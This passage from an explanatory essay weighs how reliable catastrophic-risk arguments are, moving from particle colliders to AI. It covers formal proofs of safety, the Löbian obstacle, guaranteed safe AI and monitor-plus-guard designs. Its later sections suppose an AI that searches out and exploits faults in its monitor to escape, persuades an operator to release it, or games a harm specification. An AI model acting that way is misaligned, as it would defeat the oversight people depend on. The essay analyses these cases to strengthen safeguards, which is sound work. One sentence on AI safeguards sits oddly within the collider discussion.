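or about one in 100,000. This is 10,000 times the calculated risk, and nearly all of it comes from the possible flaw. Refining the calculation until it gives one in a trillion would lower the total by only about 0.01%, while halving the chance of a flaw would halve it.

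The correction matters much less for large risks. A flaw could also mean that the true risk is lower than the calculated one, but if the calculated risk is one in a billion, the true risk can be lower by at most one in a billion.

One objection is that this reasoning would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. Ord and colleagues reply that no plausible mechanism connects the two, so *not* dropping the pencil seems equally likely to destroy it. They also accept that their own argument may be flawed. But even with a 90% chance that the one-in-a-billion figure should be taken at face value, and a 10% chance that it should be one in a million, the average would still be about one in 10 million.

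### Theory, model and calculation

Ord and colleagues divide a risk assessment into three parts, each of which can be wrong. The *theory* is the general background knowledge, the *model* applies it to the specific case, and the *calculation* produces the risk estimate.

Lord Kelvin's estimate of the Earth's age was wrong because the theory behind it was incomplete. He calculated from the planet's heat that it was 20 to 40 million years old, but nobody yet knew about radioactivity, which supplies extra heat. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test made a modelling error. They left out reactions involving one form of lithium, so they expected at most eight megatons and got 15. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 to a calculation error, when one program used imperial units and another expected metric ones.

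There are no good statistics on errors in risk assessments, so Ord and colleagues looked at other fields. One analysis of biomedical papers estimated that journals would retract between one in 1,000 and one in 100 papers if all journals received as much scrutiny as the top ones. Hospital staff get the dose wrong in 1% to 2% of cases. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11% of the statistical results contained errors, mostly in rounding or copying.

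None of these is a rate for safety assessments. Many of the errors would not change a paper's conclusion, and people assessing a possible catastrophe presumably check their work more carefully. But journals retract only some of the papers that are seriously wrong. One in 1,000 therefore seems a fair starting estimate of the chance that a careful argument is wrong, and anyone who claims one in a million should have to explain why.

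Estimating the three layers separately also shows which checks are worth making. If the chance of failure is 1 in 10,000 for the theory, 1 in 100 for the model and 1 in 1,000 for the calculation, the chance that at least one fails is about 1.1%. A second team that caught every calculation error would reduce this only to about 1.0%, because the model is by far the most likely to fail.

### Particle colliders

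Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) opened in New York in 2000, some people feared that it might create *strangelets*, hypothetical lumps of matter that could convert the whole planet into more of the same. One team of physicists calculated from the observed rate of exploding stars that the risk was below one in 500 million per year of operation. Ord and colleagues count about 30 steps in that argument. If each step has a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error is about 0.3%, over a million times the calculated limit.

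Physicists also misread what their figures meant. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (Kent, 2003) points out that the same team called it safe to run the collider for 500 million years. If the risk were as high as the team's limit allowed, the chance of destroying the Earth in that time would be 63%. A second team wrote that a limit of about one in 10,000 left "a comfortable margin of error", but withdrew the comment after Kent criticised it. The second team relied mainly on theoretical arguments against strangelets, and most physicists found those arguments convincing.

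Another problem was using survival as evidence of safety. Cosmic rays have struck the Earth and Moon for billions of years without destroying them, but nobody would be alive to observe the Earth's destruction. In *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?* (2005), Tegmark and Bostrom tried to correct for this. They argued that if planets were often destroyed, most observers would live on planets that formed earlier than ours, and they put the risk from colliders below one in a trillion per year. In *Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom*, Kent replied that a constant rate of destruction would affect early and late planets equally, so we cannot infer that rate from the Earth's formation date. If he is right, the attempt to correct the safety argument was also fundamentally flawed.

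The safety case for the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, was much better. Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008) estimated in *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* that cosmic rays had already carried out the equivalent of 100,000 LHC programmes on Earth and 10³¹ across the visible universe. The survival of distant stars is better evidence than the Earth's survival, because we would still be here to notice if those stars were disappearing.

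However, cosmic rays produce fast particles that might fly straight through a planet, whereas a collider could produce slow ones that stay. Giddings and Mangano (2008), in *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes*, therefore built an argument in layers about the microscopic black holes that the LHC might create:

- Such black holes should evaporate almost instantly.
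- If they didn't, most should carry an electric charge. Those made by cosmic rays would then have stopped inside the Earth and the Sun, which are still here.
- If they were both stable and neutral, the danger would depend on the distance below which extra dimensions strengthen gravity. Below about 20 nanometres, a black hole would grow too slowly to matter within the solar system's lifetime. Above about 1.5 nanometres, cosmic rays would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can see.

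The two ranges in the last step overlap, so together they cover every case. The layers also support each other unusually well. According to Ellis and colleagues, a black hole would lose its charge through much the same physics that would make it evaporate. If physicists are wrong about evaporation, the black holes would probably stay charged, and the second layer would hold. AI safeguards tend to fail together, because the same cause can defeat several at once.

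Ord and colleagues still thought the LHC needed more analysis. If society accepted at most 1,000 expected deaths, and the safety argument had a 1 in 10,000 chance of a serious flaw, the risk of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. They saw no basis for assuming that it was. But this condition is easier to meet than it looks, because most flaws would leave the Earth safe. A disaster would also require extra dimensions and several other physical phenomena that nobody has observed.

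CERN's 2008 review was weaker on independence. *The Black Hole Case* (2009) notes that CERN never presented the review group as independent. Four of the five members worked at CERN, including Mangano, who had co-written the black-hole analysis the group relied on. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Mangano once spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰. A probability that small adds practically nothing to the total risk, which depends almost entirely on whether the argument is sound.

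### Could a bomb ignite the air?

The earlier fear that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere, for which Compton reportedly set his limit of three in a million, was simpler to answer. Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Edward Teller wrote up the calculations in 1946, a year after the first atomic test. They compared the energy nitrogen nuclei would release by fusing in very hot air with the energy the air would lose as radiation. According to the summary quoted in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, the losses "always overcompensate the gains".

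The 1946 report *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs* deliberately exaggerated how readily nitrogen reacts. Under that assumption, the ratio of energy losses to gains fell to about 1.6 at extreme temperatures, according to Today I Found Out's *Is It Really Possible for a Nuke to Ignite the Atmosphere?* Eight years later, Castle Bravo's designers underestimated its yield by a larger factor. But the 1.6 was based on pessimistic assumptions, and it applied at temperatures that no planned bomb could produce in a large enough volume of air.

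Kent notes that the report gives no probability of catastrophe and no way to derive one. The report also acknowledges that the reaction might spread in a more complicated way, and recommends further work. Its conclusion was credible because it depended on well-tested physics and left a margin for what its authors didn't know.

### What could play that part for AI?

The safety case for the LHC could draw on cosmic rays, which had long produced more energetic collisions than the collider would. AI has no equivalent evidence, because nobody has observed a self-improving system more capable than the next one to be built. Experience with weaker systems is more like having data only from smaller colliders. Even in physics, a safety argument doesn't automatically cover the next machine. *Possibility of hypothetical stable micro black hole production* (Sokolov and Pshirkov, 2016) repeated the black-hole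 analysis for a proposed collider about seven times as energetic as the LHC.

The best candidate is the physics of the hardware. A computer can't compute without electricity, and a signal needs a physical path out of a building. Giddings and Mangano's argument doesn't depend on what happens inside a black hole. Similarly, a containment engineer could assume the worst about an AI's aims and abilities and ask what its hardware physically permits. This could support a strong claim about a sealed, unpowered machine, but a much weaker one about a working system whose output people read and act on, because no well-tested theory limits what that output might persuade them to do.

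A flaw is also more dangerous when the system can look for it. If the chance of a flaw is one in 1,000 and a flaw leads to failure 1% of the time, the total risk is about one in 100,000. If a capable AI would find and exploit the flaw half the time, the total risk rises to about one in 2,000.

### Are AI catastrophe estimates too unreliable for policy?

Most published probabilities of an AI catastrophe are personal estimates, often called P(doom), rather than the results of detailed calculations. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) finds no standard method for producing them, and the columnist Tim Harford mocks the practice in *The problem with P(doom)* (2026), asking why people don't "just make up a number". The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) contrasts a 25% chance of human extinction within a few decades, which it attributes to Anthropic's chief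 executive, Dario Amodei, with experts' estimate of a 2% chance of an AI-related catastrophe by 2050.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in detail against such numbers in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They see three ways to justify a probability. The first is to count similar past events, but nothing similar to extinction by AI has happened. The second is to derive the probability from a trusted theory. Asteroid researchers combine both methods, using thousands of small impacts and known physics to estimate how often large ones occur, but AI has no comparable theory. That leaves the third, personal judgement. In a months-long forecasting tournament in 2022, the median estimate of extinction from AI by 2100 was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among *superforecasters*, people with excellent records at predicting other events.

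Narayanan and Kapoor argue that we can't tell who is right from a good forecasting record. They imagine two forecasters who both know every true probability, but the second never gives a forecast below 1%. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between zero and one, it would take around a hundred million forecasts to show that the second forecaster is worse, even under the more sensitive of two common scoring rules.

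That result depends on the mix of questions. If someone gave a 1% chance to each of 1,000 independent events whose real chance was one in a million, probably none would happen. If the 1% estimates were correct, the chance of none happening would be only about one in 23,000. Testers can therefore detect people who exaggerate rare risks in general. But such a test wouldn't show who is good at estimating the risk from AI, so the lack of similar events remains the better objection.

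Superforecasters and AI experts were about equally accurate overall on the tournament's 38 short-term questions that had resolved by mid-2025, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. Both groups had underestimated AI progress, and the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters did so more. This later evidence weakens the case for trusting superforecasters over AI experts, as Narayanan and Kapoor would if they had to choose. Predicting test scores differs from predicting extinction, but anyone who expects slow progress has a reason to expect less danger this century.

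*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues the opposing view, that governments can't avoid using rough and contested probability estimates when doing nothing is one of the options. Suppose a safety measure costs $10 billion and would halve the risk of a disaster that would cost $10 trillion. On expected cost, the measure is worth buying if the risk is above 0.2%. A government that believes these figures and still refuses to buy it is acting as if the risk were lower than that.

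Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to act, but they reject restrictions on AI development, which they think would probably increase the risk. A reader commenting on the essay asks how they can be confident of that if the risk is so hard to estimate. This objection seems right, since a claim that a policy raises a risk is also a forecast. Their best argument, about legitimacy, is that a private person may act on a hunch, but a government that limits people's freedom owes them reasons they can examine, and a bare estimate of 10% doesn't provide any.

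### Independent assessments

A second assessment helps because both would have to be wrong. If each has a 1% chance of a serious flaw and the flaws are independent, both will be flawed once in 10,000 times. If each assessment shares a tenth of its flaws with the other, both will be flawed about once in 900 times.

Agreement among AI models about AI risk can be misleading. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) asked 241 models the same question. Their median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers ranged from 3.5% to 15.8%. Among 1,321 human AI researchers, the middle 90% ranged from 0% to 70%. The models referred to surveys, experts or forecasters in 18% of their explanations. Kauk concludes that the models are probably repeating what people have written, as shaped by their training, so their answers are far from being 241 independent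 assessments. The same doubt applies to the Forecasting Research Institute's new dashboard, which combines forecasts from several leading models, even if those models are accurate on ordinary questions.

Ord and colleagues recommend having other people repeat the calculations and looking for different theories that lead to the same result. They also suggest that one team assess the risk while another tries to show that the danger is real, and that each criticise the other's work. Carpenter and colleagues likewise want their scenario writers and underwriters to work independently. Kent proposes involving experts with no stake in the experiment and agreeing on the acceptable risk well in advance.

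### Deciding without a single number

Assessors can report a range when they don't trust any one figure. Bates argues in *'Dissolving' AI Risk* that an average is misleading when the uncertainty covers several powers of ten. The plant described earlier had a risk that was probably one in a million but possibly one in 1,000. The average was about one in 10,000, which is not close to either possibility. That average is still the right figure for calculating expected deaths, but the range shows the value of finding out which possibility is true.

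Another approach is to start from the decision, as a doctoral researcher suggested in a comment on the blog of the AI critic Gary Marcus. The $10 billion measure was worth buying at any risk above 0.2%. If the tournament's estimates applied to that disaster, the AI experts' 3% and the superforecasters' 0.38% would both exceed that threshold, so the measure would be worth buying whichever was right. If it cost $50 billion, the threshold would rise to 1%, and the decision would depend on which estimate was right.

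Narayanan and Kapoor want policies that suit a range of risk estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) similarly recommends looking for measures that work under many plausible conditions. Better monitoring of AI agents might qualify, since it also catches ordinary fraud and mistakes. A long halt to self-improvement would not qualify, because it is hard to justify if the risk is tiny.

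Decision theorists also have a rule called *maximin*, under which people choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad, without using probabilities. It works well if one option can end in extinction and the other can't. But if building superintelligence and refusing to build it could both end in extinction, the rule doesn't favor either, and people must again estimate which is more likely to cause it.

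### Does a proof of zero risk escape the argument?

A proof that a disaster is impossible makes P(*X* given *A*) equal to zero. The other half of the formula remains:

P(*X*) = P(*X* given not *A*) × P(not *A*)

If the assessment has a one-in-1,000 chance of being flawed, and the risk is 1% if it is, the overall risk is again one in 100,000. That figure is practically the same whether the assessment claims zero risk or a risk of one in a billion.

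A proof can still be better evidence if it makes a flaw less likely. A computer can check every step, which removes nearly all calculation errors. But it can't check whether the mathematical description fits the real machine, or whether the theorem's definition of "safe" covers everything people care about. In the earlier three-layer example, perfect calculation reduced the chance of a flaw only from 1.1% to 1.0%. To reduce it much further, the developer would need evidence about the machine and its surroundings.

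The formula also applies to arguments that disaster is certain. Suppose someone claims to have proved that nobody can control a superintelligence. If there is a 10% chance that the proof is flawed, and a 20% risk of disaster if it is flawed, the total risk falls from 100% to 92%. Few people would build the system at either figure. A small chance of error matters far more for a claim of zero risk, because it can raise the total above any worthwhile limit on extinction risk.

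## Proof of safety and the probability of having no faults

A proof of safety shows that a system, as described, has a stated property if the stated assumptions hold. For example, an engineer might prove that a boiler's control program closes the fuel valve whenever the pressure sensor reads above ten bar. The engineer writes the program and the requirement in a formal language, and software checks every step of the proof that the program meets the requirement. The result covers every possible input, which testing can rarely do. But it doesn't cover a sensor that sticks at nine bar, a valve that has rusted open or a boiler that bursts at eight bar, because the description leaves them out.

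Rushby (2009), in *Software Verification and System Assurance*, classifies the ways a program can fail even after it has been proved correct. The requirements may be wrong, which seems to be the main source of failure in safety-critical systems. Engineers may translate sound requirements into the formal language incorrectly, or the code that runs may differ from the design they verified. The software that checks the proof may also have a bug.

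Rushby thinks that once the requirements are settled, the biggest danger is mistranslating them into formal language, which leaves engineers with a valid proof of the wrong statement. When researchers ran automated checks on a number of formal specifications that people had written without such help, they found flaws in most of them. Rushby is least worried about the checking software, which non-specialists tend to worry about most, because he knows of no case in which a false theorem from a major proof system was then used elsewhere.

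### A machine that changes itself only after a proof

Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, designed a self-improving program that has to prove the value of every change before making it. One part of the program acts in the world, and another searches for proofs. The program starts with axioms that describe its hardware, its own code, whatever its designers know about the environment, and a *utility function*, which is a formula that scores future success. The search produces candidate rewrites, each with an attempted proof, until it finds a proof that

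utility of making this rewrite now > utility of leaving the program as it is

The program then makes the rewrite, which can replace any part of it, including the part that searches for proofs.

The right-hand side includes the value of every rewrite that the unchanged program might find later. A rewrite therefore passes only if making it now is worth more than waiting for a better one. Schmidhuber concludes that each change is the best available according to the utility function, if the axioms are consistent. The program doesn't always need to calculate the two utilities. If a rewrite takes a second and doubles the speed of a subroutine that will run for years, it may be easy to prove that the rewrite is worthwhile.

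The machine has to ignore any improvement that it can't prove useful. The logician Kurt Gödel showed that any consistent set of axioms strong enough for ordinary arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. A real machine would also run out of time before finding many of the proofs that do exist.

The main limitation for containment is that the theorem concerns usefulness and not safety. In Schmidhuber's example, if the machine earns the most reward by repeating one simple action as fast as possible, it might delete most of its own software, including the proof search. A machine with a lifespan of 100 years might spend ten years building faster hardware from the resources around it, if it could prove that this would raise its expected reward. If the utility function omits something that people care about, every proof will omit it too. An operator would have to add a safety condition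 to the theorem that the machine must prove.

More recent self-improving systems select changes by testing instead. *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, by Wang, Piękos, Schmidhuber and colleagues, discusses coding agents that edit their own code and keep a family tree of the resulting versions. Developers had favoured versions that scored well on programming tests, assuming these would also produce the best descendants. Wang and colleagues found that a version's score is a poor indicator of its potential for further improvement.

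### Trusting a successor that reasons the same way

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff described a further problem for an agent that builds a successor in 2013, and Hibbard explains it in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014). The agent acts only after proving that the action will achieve its goal, and it wants to build a successor that follows the same rule and uses the same axioms. It can't work out in advance everything the successor will do, so it needs a general guarantee that whatever the successor proves is true.

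Löb's theorem prevents this. It says that if a set of axioms strong enough for arithmetic can prove "if statement *S* is provable, then *S* is true", it can also prove *S* itself. Let *S* be "0 = 1". Since 0 = 1 is false, "if 0 = 1 is provable, then 0 = 1" amounts to the claim that 0 = 1 can't be proved from these axioms, which means that the axioms are consistent. If the axioms could prove this claim, then by Löb's theorem they could also prove 0 = 1, and would therefore be inconsistent.

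The agent therefore can't prove that its axioms are trustworthy, whether in itself or in a successor that shares them. It can prove this only for a successor with weaker axioms, which can in turn approve only a successor with still weaker ones. Each generation can prove less than the one before, which is a problem for a process meant to produce improvement. Researchers call this the *Löbian obstacle*. MIRI's *New report* (2015) introduced a technical report by Fallenstein and Soares that continued the work, on reliable reasoning for self-improving agents.

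Haider, in *The Impossibility of AI Containment*, goes too far in taking the obstacle as proof that no containment can be foolproof. Löb's theorem rules out a blanket guarantee for everything a successor will ever prove. It doesn't stop the agent, or an engineer, from proving one particular property of the successor's code, such as that it never opens a network connection. Someone outside the system can also use stronger axioms. Rushby describes HOL Light, a proof checker with a core of about 400 lines. It can't prove its own soundness, but a strengthened version has proved the original sound.

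Haider also cites the argument that nobody can verify the safety of a system whose behaviour is truly unexpected. A chess program that plays better than its programmer is a counterexample, because the programmer can't predict its moves but can still prove that they will all be legal.

Hibbard tries to avoid the obstacle by arguing that the universe can hold only a finite amount of information, so an agent can reason about its actions without the infinite sets on which the theorem depends. In principle, a computer can settle a claim about a finite number of cases by checking each one. However, a memory of just 1,000 bits has about 10³⁰¹ possible states, far too many to check. Hibbard accepts that a real agent would often have to search for a shorter proof and might not find one.

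### No general test for harm

*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) argues that no procedure can correctly decide, for every possible program, whether running it will harm people. The argument starts from the *halting problem*, which is to determine whether a given program will eventually stop or run forever on a given input. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can decide this correctly in every case.

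Suppose that someone did have a perfect harm checker. Take any program *T*, and build a new program that does two things in order:

1. It runs *T* in isolation, where *T* can't affect anyone.
2. If *T* stops, it carries out an action that harms people.

The new program causes harm if *T* stops and does nothing harmful if *T* runs forever. The harm checker's verdict on the new program would therefore reveal whether *T* stops. Since Turing proved that no program can determine this for every *T*, the perfect harm checker can't exist.

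Alfonseca and colleagues define containment as blocking a program when there is reason to predict harm and allowing it otherwise. They conclude that, at best, people will have to accept an error rate that is "arbitrarily small, yet positive". Haider draws the policy conclusion that people should give up on absolute control and manage the risk instead, which would favour risk targets over a zero-failure standard.

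But the theorem is about a single procedure that has to judge all programs, and engineers can choose which programs to judge. They can write a program that is easy to prove things about. If every loop in it repeats a fixed number of times, for instance, they know that it will stop.

An operator can also use a checker that labels each program "proved safe" or "not proved", and run only the programs proved safe. As long as its assumptions hold, this checker never approves a harmful program, but it may reject harmless ones. The theorem rules out a checker that makes neither kind of mistake, but it allows one that only rejects harmless programs. A positive error rate therefore doesn't have to mean a positive rate of harm.

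Alfonseca and colleagues anticipate part of this reply. They agree that formal verification works for restricted kinds of program, such as those that schedule trains. But they think a superintelligence useful enough to help with epidemics or poverty couldn't be restricted in this way, because it would need to run arbitrary programs and take in the state of the whole world. That may be true, but it is a judgement about usefulness, not part of the theorem. An operator who rejected every program not proved safe would lose fewer good ones as people and machines became better at finding proofs.

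*Limits to Verification and Validation of Agentic Behavior* (2016) makes a more practical objection. Proving that a particular agent behaves well is extremely hard even when it is possible, and people have to repeat the work for every revision of the agent's software. If a system revises itself constantly, this could make proof impossible in practice.

### Guaranteed safe AI

In 2023, Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro proposed building AI systems from parts with provable properties. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes the plan. Engineers would start with simple sensors, memory devices and processors, each with a physics-based proof that it meets its specification, and with a protocol that reveals any tampering. They would then combine these into larger systems and use the proofs about the parts to prove properties of the whole. The hardware matters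 because attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting the physical properties of the chips. Where possible, developers would also replace neural networks with ordinary code that does the same job and is easier to verify.

Some of the suggested applications are narrow enough to be plausible. One is a DNA synthesiser that provably can't make certain pathogens. Another is an AI chip that provably works only in one place, stops after a set time or responds to a remote off switch. Proofs about such chips would be useful for containment because they would not depend on the AI's goals.

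Tegmark and Omohundro are also among the co-authors of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, which extends the idea to a whole family of methods. Each method has three parts:

- A *world model* describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings.
- A *safety specification* defines which effects are acceptable.
- A *verifier* produces a guarantee that the AI meets the specification, according to the world model.

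The guarantee can be absolute or probabilistic. It can be a proof that the AI always meets the specification, an upper limit on the probability that it doesn't, or an estimate that approaches such a limit as the verifier uses more computing power. Dalrymple and colleagues also want the specification to include the level of risk society has chosen to accept. A developer could then set a risk target and try to prove that the system meets it.

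"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" grades verifiers from 0 to 10 and counts only the top three grades as strong. Ordinary testing is near the bottom. A proof that failure has zero probability and a proof that its probability is below one in a million can both earn a 9, since both give sound upper bounds. Either bound holds only if the world model is right.

They also give a simple formula for what happens if it may be wrong. If the model has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each step, and a proof shows that the AI is safe for *n* steps according to the model, then the chance that it is safe in reality is at least

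(1 − ε)ⁿ

If ε is one in a million, the guaranteed chance of safety is 99% after 10,000 steps but only 37% after a million. A proof of zero risk within the model can therefore leave a large real-world risk if the system runs long enough.

Critics object that nobody can prove that the world model is accurate. This is hardest where the model has to include people. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that the model could allow for a set of possible human behaviours, and that the verifier could prove the system safe for all of them. But in a model of containment, the set should include an operator whom the AI persuades to let it out. Nobody can then prove that the AI stays in, unless the model leaves that behaviour out and assumes without proof that the operator won't be persuaded.

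Dalrymple and colleagues reply that an AI can be a serious danger only if it can plan reliably in the real world, in which case accurate models of the world must be possible. This is not very reassuring, because an AI planning one escape needs to predict only the events that affect that plan, while a safety proof has to cover every plan the AI might choose. Their better reply is that every approach to AI safety makes assumptions about the world, and a written world model at least lets other people examine them.

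The definition of harm is also unproved. Whether advice harms someone can depend on many facts about their life. A developer could instead forbid advice that the AI *believes* to be harmful, but would need a reliable way to read its beliefs. A simpler measure can fail when a capable system optimises for it. If the specification counts hospital admissions as harm, for example, the AI could satisfy it by keeping sick people out of hospital. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge these difficulties and point out that most other approaches to AI safety also require developers to specify what they want from the system.

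*Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) calls the proposals for guaranteed safe AI "speculative". To show that a system has no faults, engineers need to understand its internal workings thoroughly, and Bloomfield and Rushby consider this infeasible for current AI. They would trust the AI as little as possible and surround it with simpler guard systems, some of which engineers can verify by conventional methods. The two positions partly overlap, because Dalrymple and colleagues also allow the AI to remain a black box if the verifier can show that its outputs are safe.

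The British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, where Dalrymple worked when the paper came out, has funded research on this approach through its Safeguarded AI programme.

### Cheaper proofs and the same specifications

Dalrymple and colleagues wrote in 2024 that proving even fairly simple properties of software took a lot of highly specialised labour, and they hoped AI would take over much of it. In 2026, AI agents wrote computer-checked proofs of major mathematical theorems in days or weeks, which suggests that proofs are quickly becoming easier to produce. The operator doesn't have to trust the AI that wrote a proof, because checking a proof is much easier than finding one. Dalrymple and colleagues note that a checker can be written in a few hundred lines of code.

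Proofs that take little effort to produce weaken the objection that people would have to redo them after every revision. An AI that designs its successor could write the proof along with the code, and a small proof-checking program could reject any successor without one.

Even when proofs are easier to produce, someone still has to specify what to prove. Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is a whole number greater than 2, and mathematicians agree on exactly what that means. Nobody has an equally precise version of "this system will not harm anyone", and an AI can prove the wrong version just as quickly as the right one. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that AI could help by criticising specifications and finding cases in which two of them disagree, but people would still have to decide which of the two they wanted.

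### The chance that a system has no faults

Bev Littlewood, one of the specialists who set out the limits of failure-free testing, distinguished a program's failure rate from the probability that it has no faults at all. A program with a failure rate of one in a million will almost certainly fail if it runs for long enough, whereas one that may have no faults might never fail. An assessor can state a probability that a program has no faults. The distinction matters to a developer who relies on a proof of safety because, if every proof might be wrong, the developer seems to be left with a small probability of failure, and so with a risk target.

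Rushby calls such software "possibly perfect". Perfect software never fails, however long it runs. Perfection is a stronger claim than correctness, since a correct program only has to meet its requirements, which may be wrong. An assessor can consider only the faults that could lead to the harm in question.

Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, use this idea to link the two kinds of safety standard. Let *p* be the probability of faultlessness, and let *q* be the probability that the program, if it does have a fault, fails on any one demand. A faultless program survives *n* demands for certain. If the demands are independent, a faulty one survives them with a probability of (1 − *q*)ⁿ. Weighting the two cases by their probabilities gives

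P(no failure in *n* demands) = *p* + (1 − *p*) × (1 − *q*)ⁿ

As *n* grows, the second term shrinks towards zero, but the first term doesn't change. The chance of never failing is therefore at least *p*, however long the system runs.

The table compares a program that certainly has a very low failure rate with one that probably has no faults but would fail much more often than the first if it had any.

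| Number of demands | Chance of no failure if the failure rate is one in a million | Chance of no failure if *p* is 99% and *q* is one in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 99.9% | 99.4% |
| 1 million | 37% | 99% |
| 10 million | 0.005% | 99% |

This is a good answer to the argument that any fixed failure rate above zero eventually means catastrophe. A 1% doubt about whether a fault exists doesn't build up the way a failure rate does. People take that risk once, when they decide to rely on the program. But if the possible failure is human extinction, 1% is still more than 3,000 times Compton's supposed limit of three in a million.

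The value of *p* is hard to estimate. Rushby and colleagues suggest asking certifiers to imagine 100 programs that have passed the same checks and to say how many might ever fail because of the kind of flaw those checks are meant to catch. Researchers could also count how many certified programs have been in use for years without a failure. Rushby and colleagues say both methods have weaknesses, and propose experiments to test whether the resulting numbers are high enough and whether certifiers find the theory believable.

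Passing tests makes the assessor more confident that the program will keep working even if it has a fault. Strigini and Povyakalo worked out the worst case, in which a faulty program fails rarely enough to have passed the tests but often enough to be likely to fail in later use. If an assessor is 90% sure that a program is faultless, and it then survives 1,000 demands, in the worst case it has a 97% chance of surviving 1,000 more and about a 93% chance of surviving another 10,000. An assessor who initially considered every failure rate equally likely would put those chances at only 50% and 9%.

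Rushby and colleagues think this explains how regulators can reasonably approve the software in a new airliner. The aircraft may make only about 1,000 test flights, while the Airbus A320 family had made more than 62 million by the time they wrote. But at the start the regulator needs enough confidence only for the few aircraft that will fly in the first six months, not for the whole lifetime of the fleet. If those fly without a failure, their record supports confidence in the larger fleet for the next six months, and so on. The record can build up this way only if the software stays the same.

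A high *p* is worth less than it may seem to someone who needs a very low probability of failure. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, consider an expert who claims that a system's failure rate is below *y* but has a doubt *x* about that claim. In the worst case, the probability that the system fails on the next demand is

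*x* + *y* − *xy*

An expert who is 99% confident of a failure rate below one in 100,000 can therefore guarantee only that the probability of failure is no more than about 1%. If the expert claims that the system has no faults, *y* is zero and the limit is *x*. The limit assumes the worst case, in which the system always fails if the claim is wrong, so a record of running without failure can lower it considerably.

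### A complex system with a simple guard

Rushby thinks that engineers could get the probability of a fault in a small, carefully verified program down to about one in 10,000. He leaves open whether a claim of one in a million would be credible. To support a stronger claim, they can combine two systems. Aircraft often have a complex system that does the work and a much simpler monitor that steps in when something looks unsafe. Let *f* be the probability that the complex system fails on a demand, and let 1 − *p* be the probability that the monitor has a fault. Then

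P(both fail on the same demand) ≤ *f* × (1 − *p*)

If each is one in 10,000, the combined probability is at most one in 100 million.

Engineers can't safely multiply two failure rates like this, because the same inputs may be hard for both programs. Littlewood and Rushby's result avoids this problem by using only one program's failure rate. Whether the monitor contains a fault was settled when it was built, so it doesn't depend on which demand arrives. The formula is conservative because it treats a faulty monitor as one that fails every time.

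The combination looks even better over a long period. A system with a constant failure rate of one in 100 million demands would have about a 1% chance of failing at least once in a million demands. The two-part system can fail only if the monitor has a fault, so its chance of ever failing is at most one in 10,000.

The British nuclear plant Sizewell B shows the practical value of a simpler second system. According to Bishop and colleagues, its computer protection system was originally supposed to fail no more than once in 10,000 demands, but experts couldn't agree that the evidence was strong enough. A review found that once in 1,000 would be enough, partly because the plant also had a simpler hardware system that engineers could make a stronger claim about. Regulators accepted the weaker figure, and later tests of the software supported it.

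The assessor's doubts about the complex system and the monitor must also be independent, because a misunderstanding that made both faulty would be a common cause of failure.

In AI containment, the complex system would be the AI with its training to behave well, and the monitor could be a simple device that cuts the AI's network connection. But the argument for multiplying the two probabilities is incomplete here, because an AI may search for faults in the monitor and act when it finds one. Suppose an AI tries to escape in one task out of 10,000 when the monitor is sound, but finds any fault that exists and then tries to escape in every task. The combined limit rises from one in 100 million to one in 10,000, the probability that the monitor has a fault, because the AI's good behaviour no longer adds protection when the monitor is faulty.

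The lower limit *p* still holds under this objection, because a faultless guard works however hard the AI tries to get past it. If the AI might search for gaps, formal proof is therefore best used to make the guard as likely as possible to be faultless.

### Does the confidence survive a rewrite?

The value of *p* applies only to one program in one setting. Rewriting the program makes both the test record and the proof out of date. Whether any confidence carries over depends on what the rewrite changed and what the proof assumed.

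Confidence in the guard can carry over to the next model if the AI can't modify the guard and the proof doesn't rely on limits to the AI's abilities. For example, a proof that a switch disconnects every cable is still valid for the next model, but a proof that the AI can't guess a password within a year is no longer valid if that model can guess a million times faster.

Amin argues in *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* that a system should be allowed to modify itself only if it proves the modification meets a specification. Researchers could then prove properties of the system even though it keeps changing. The argument can work like mathematical induction. If the first version meets the specification, and a fixed checker accepts a new version only with a proof that it does too, then every version meets the specification. The checker examines each successor separately and never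 has to guarantee that a successor's own reasoning is sound, so the Löbian obstacle doesn't arise unless the AI is allowed to replace the checker.

Under this scheme, the remaining doubt may grow much more slowly than the number of versions. If each of 100 versions had an independent one-in-1,000 chance of a fault, the chance of a fault in at least one of them would be almost 10%. But all the versions share one specification and one checker. If the only doubt is whether the specification and checker are right, the doubt for the whole series stays at one in 1,000.

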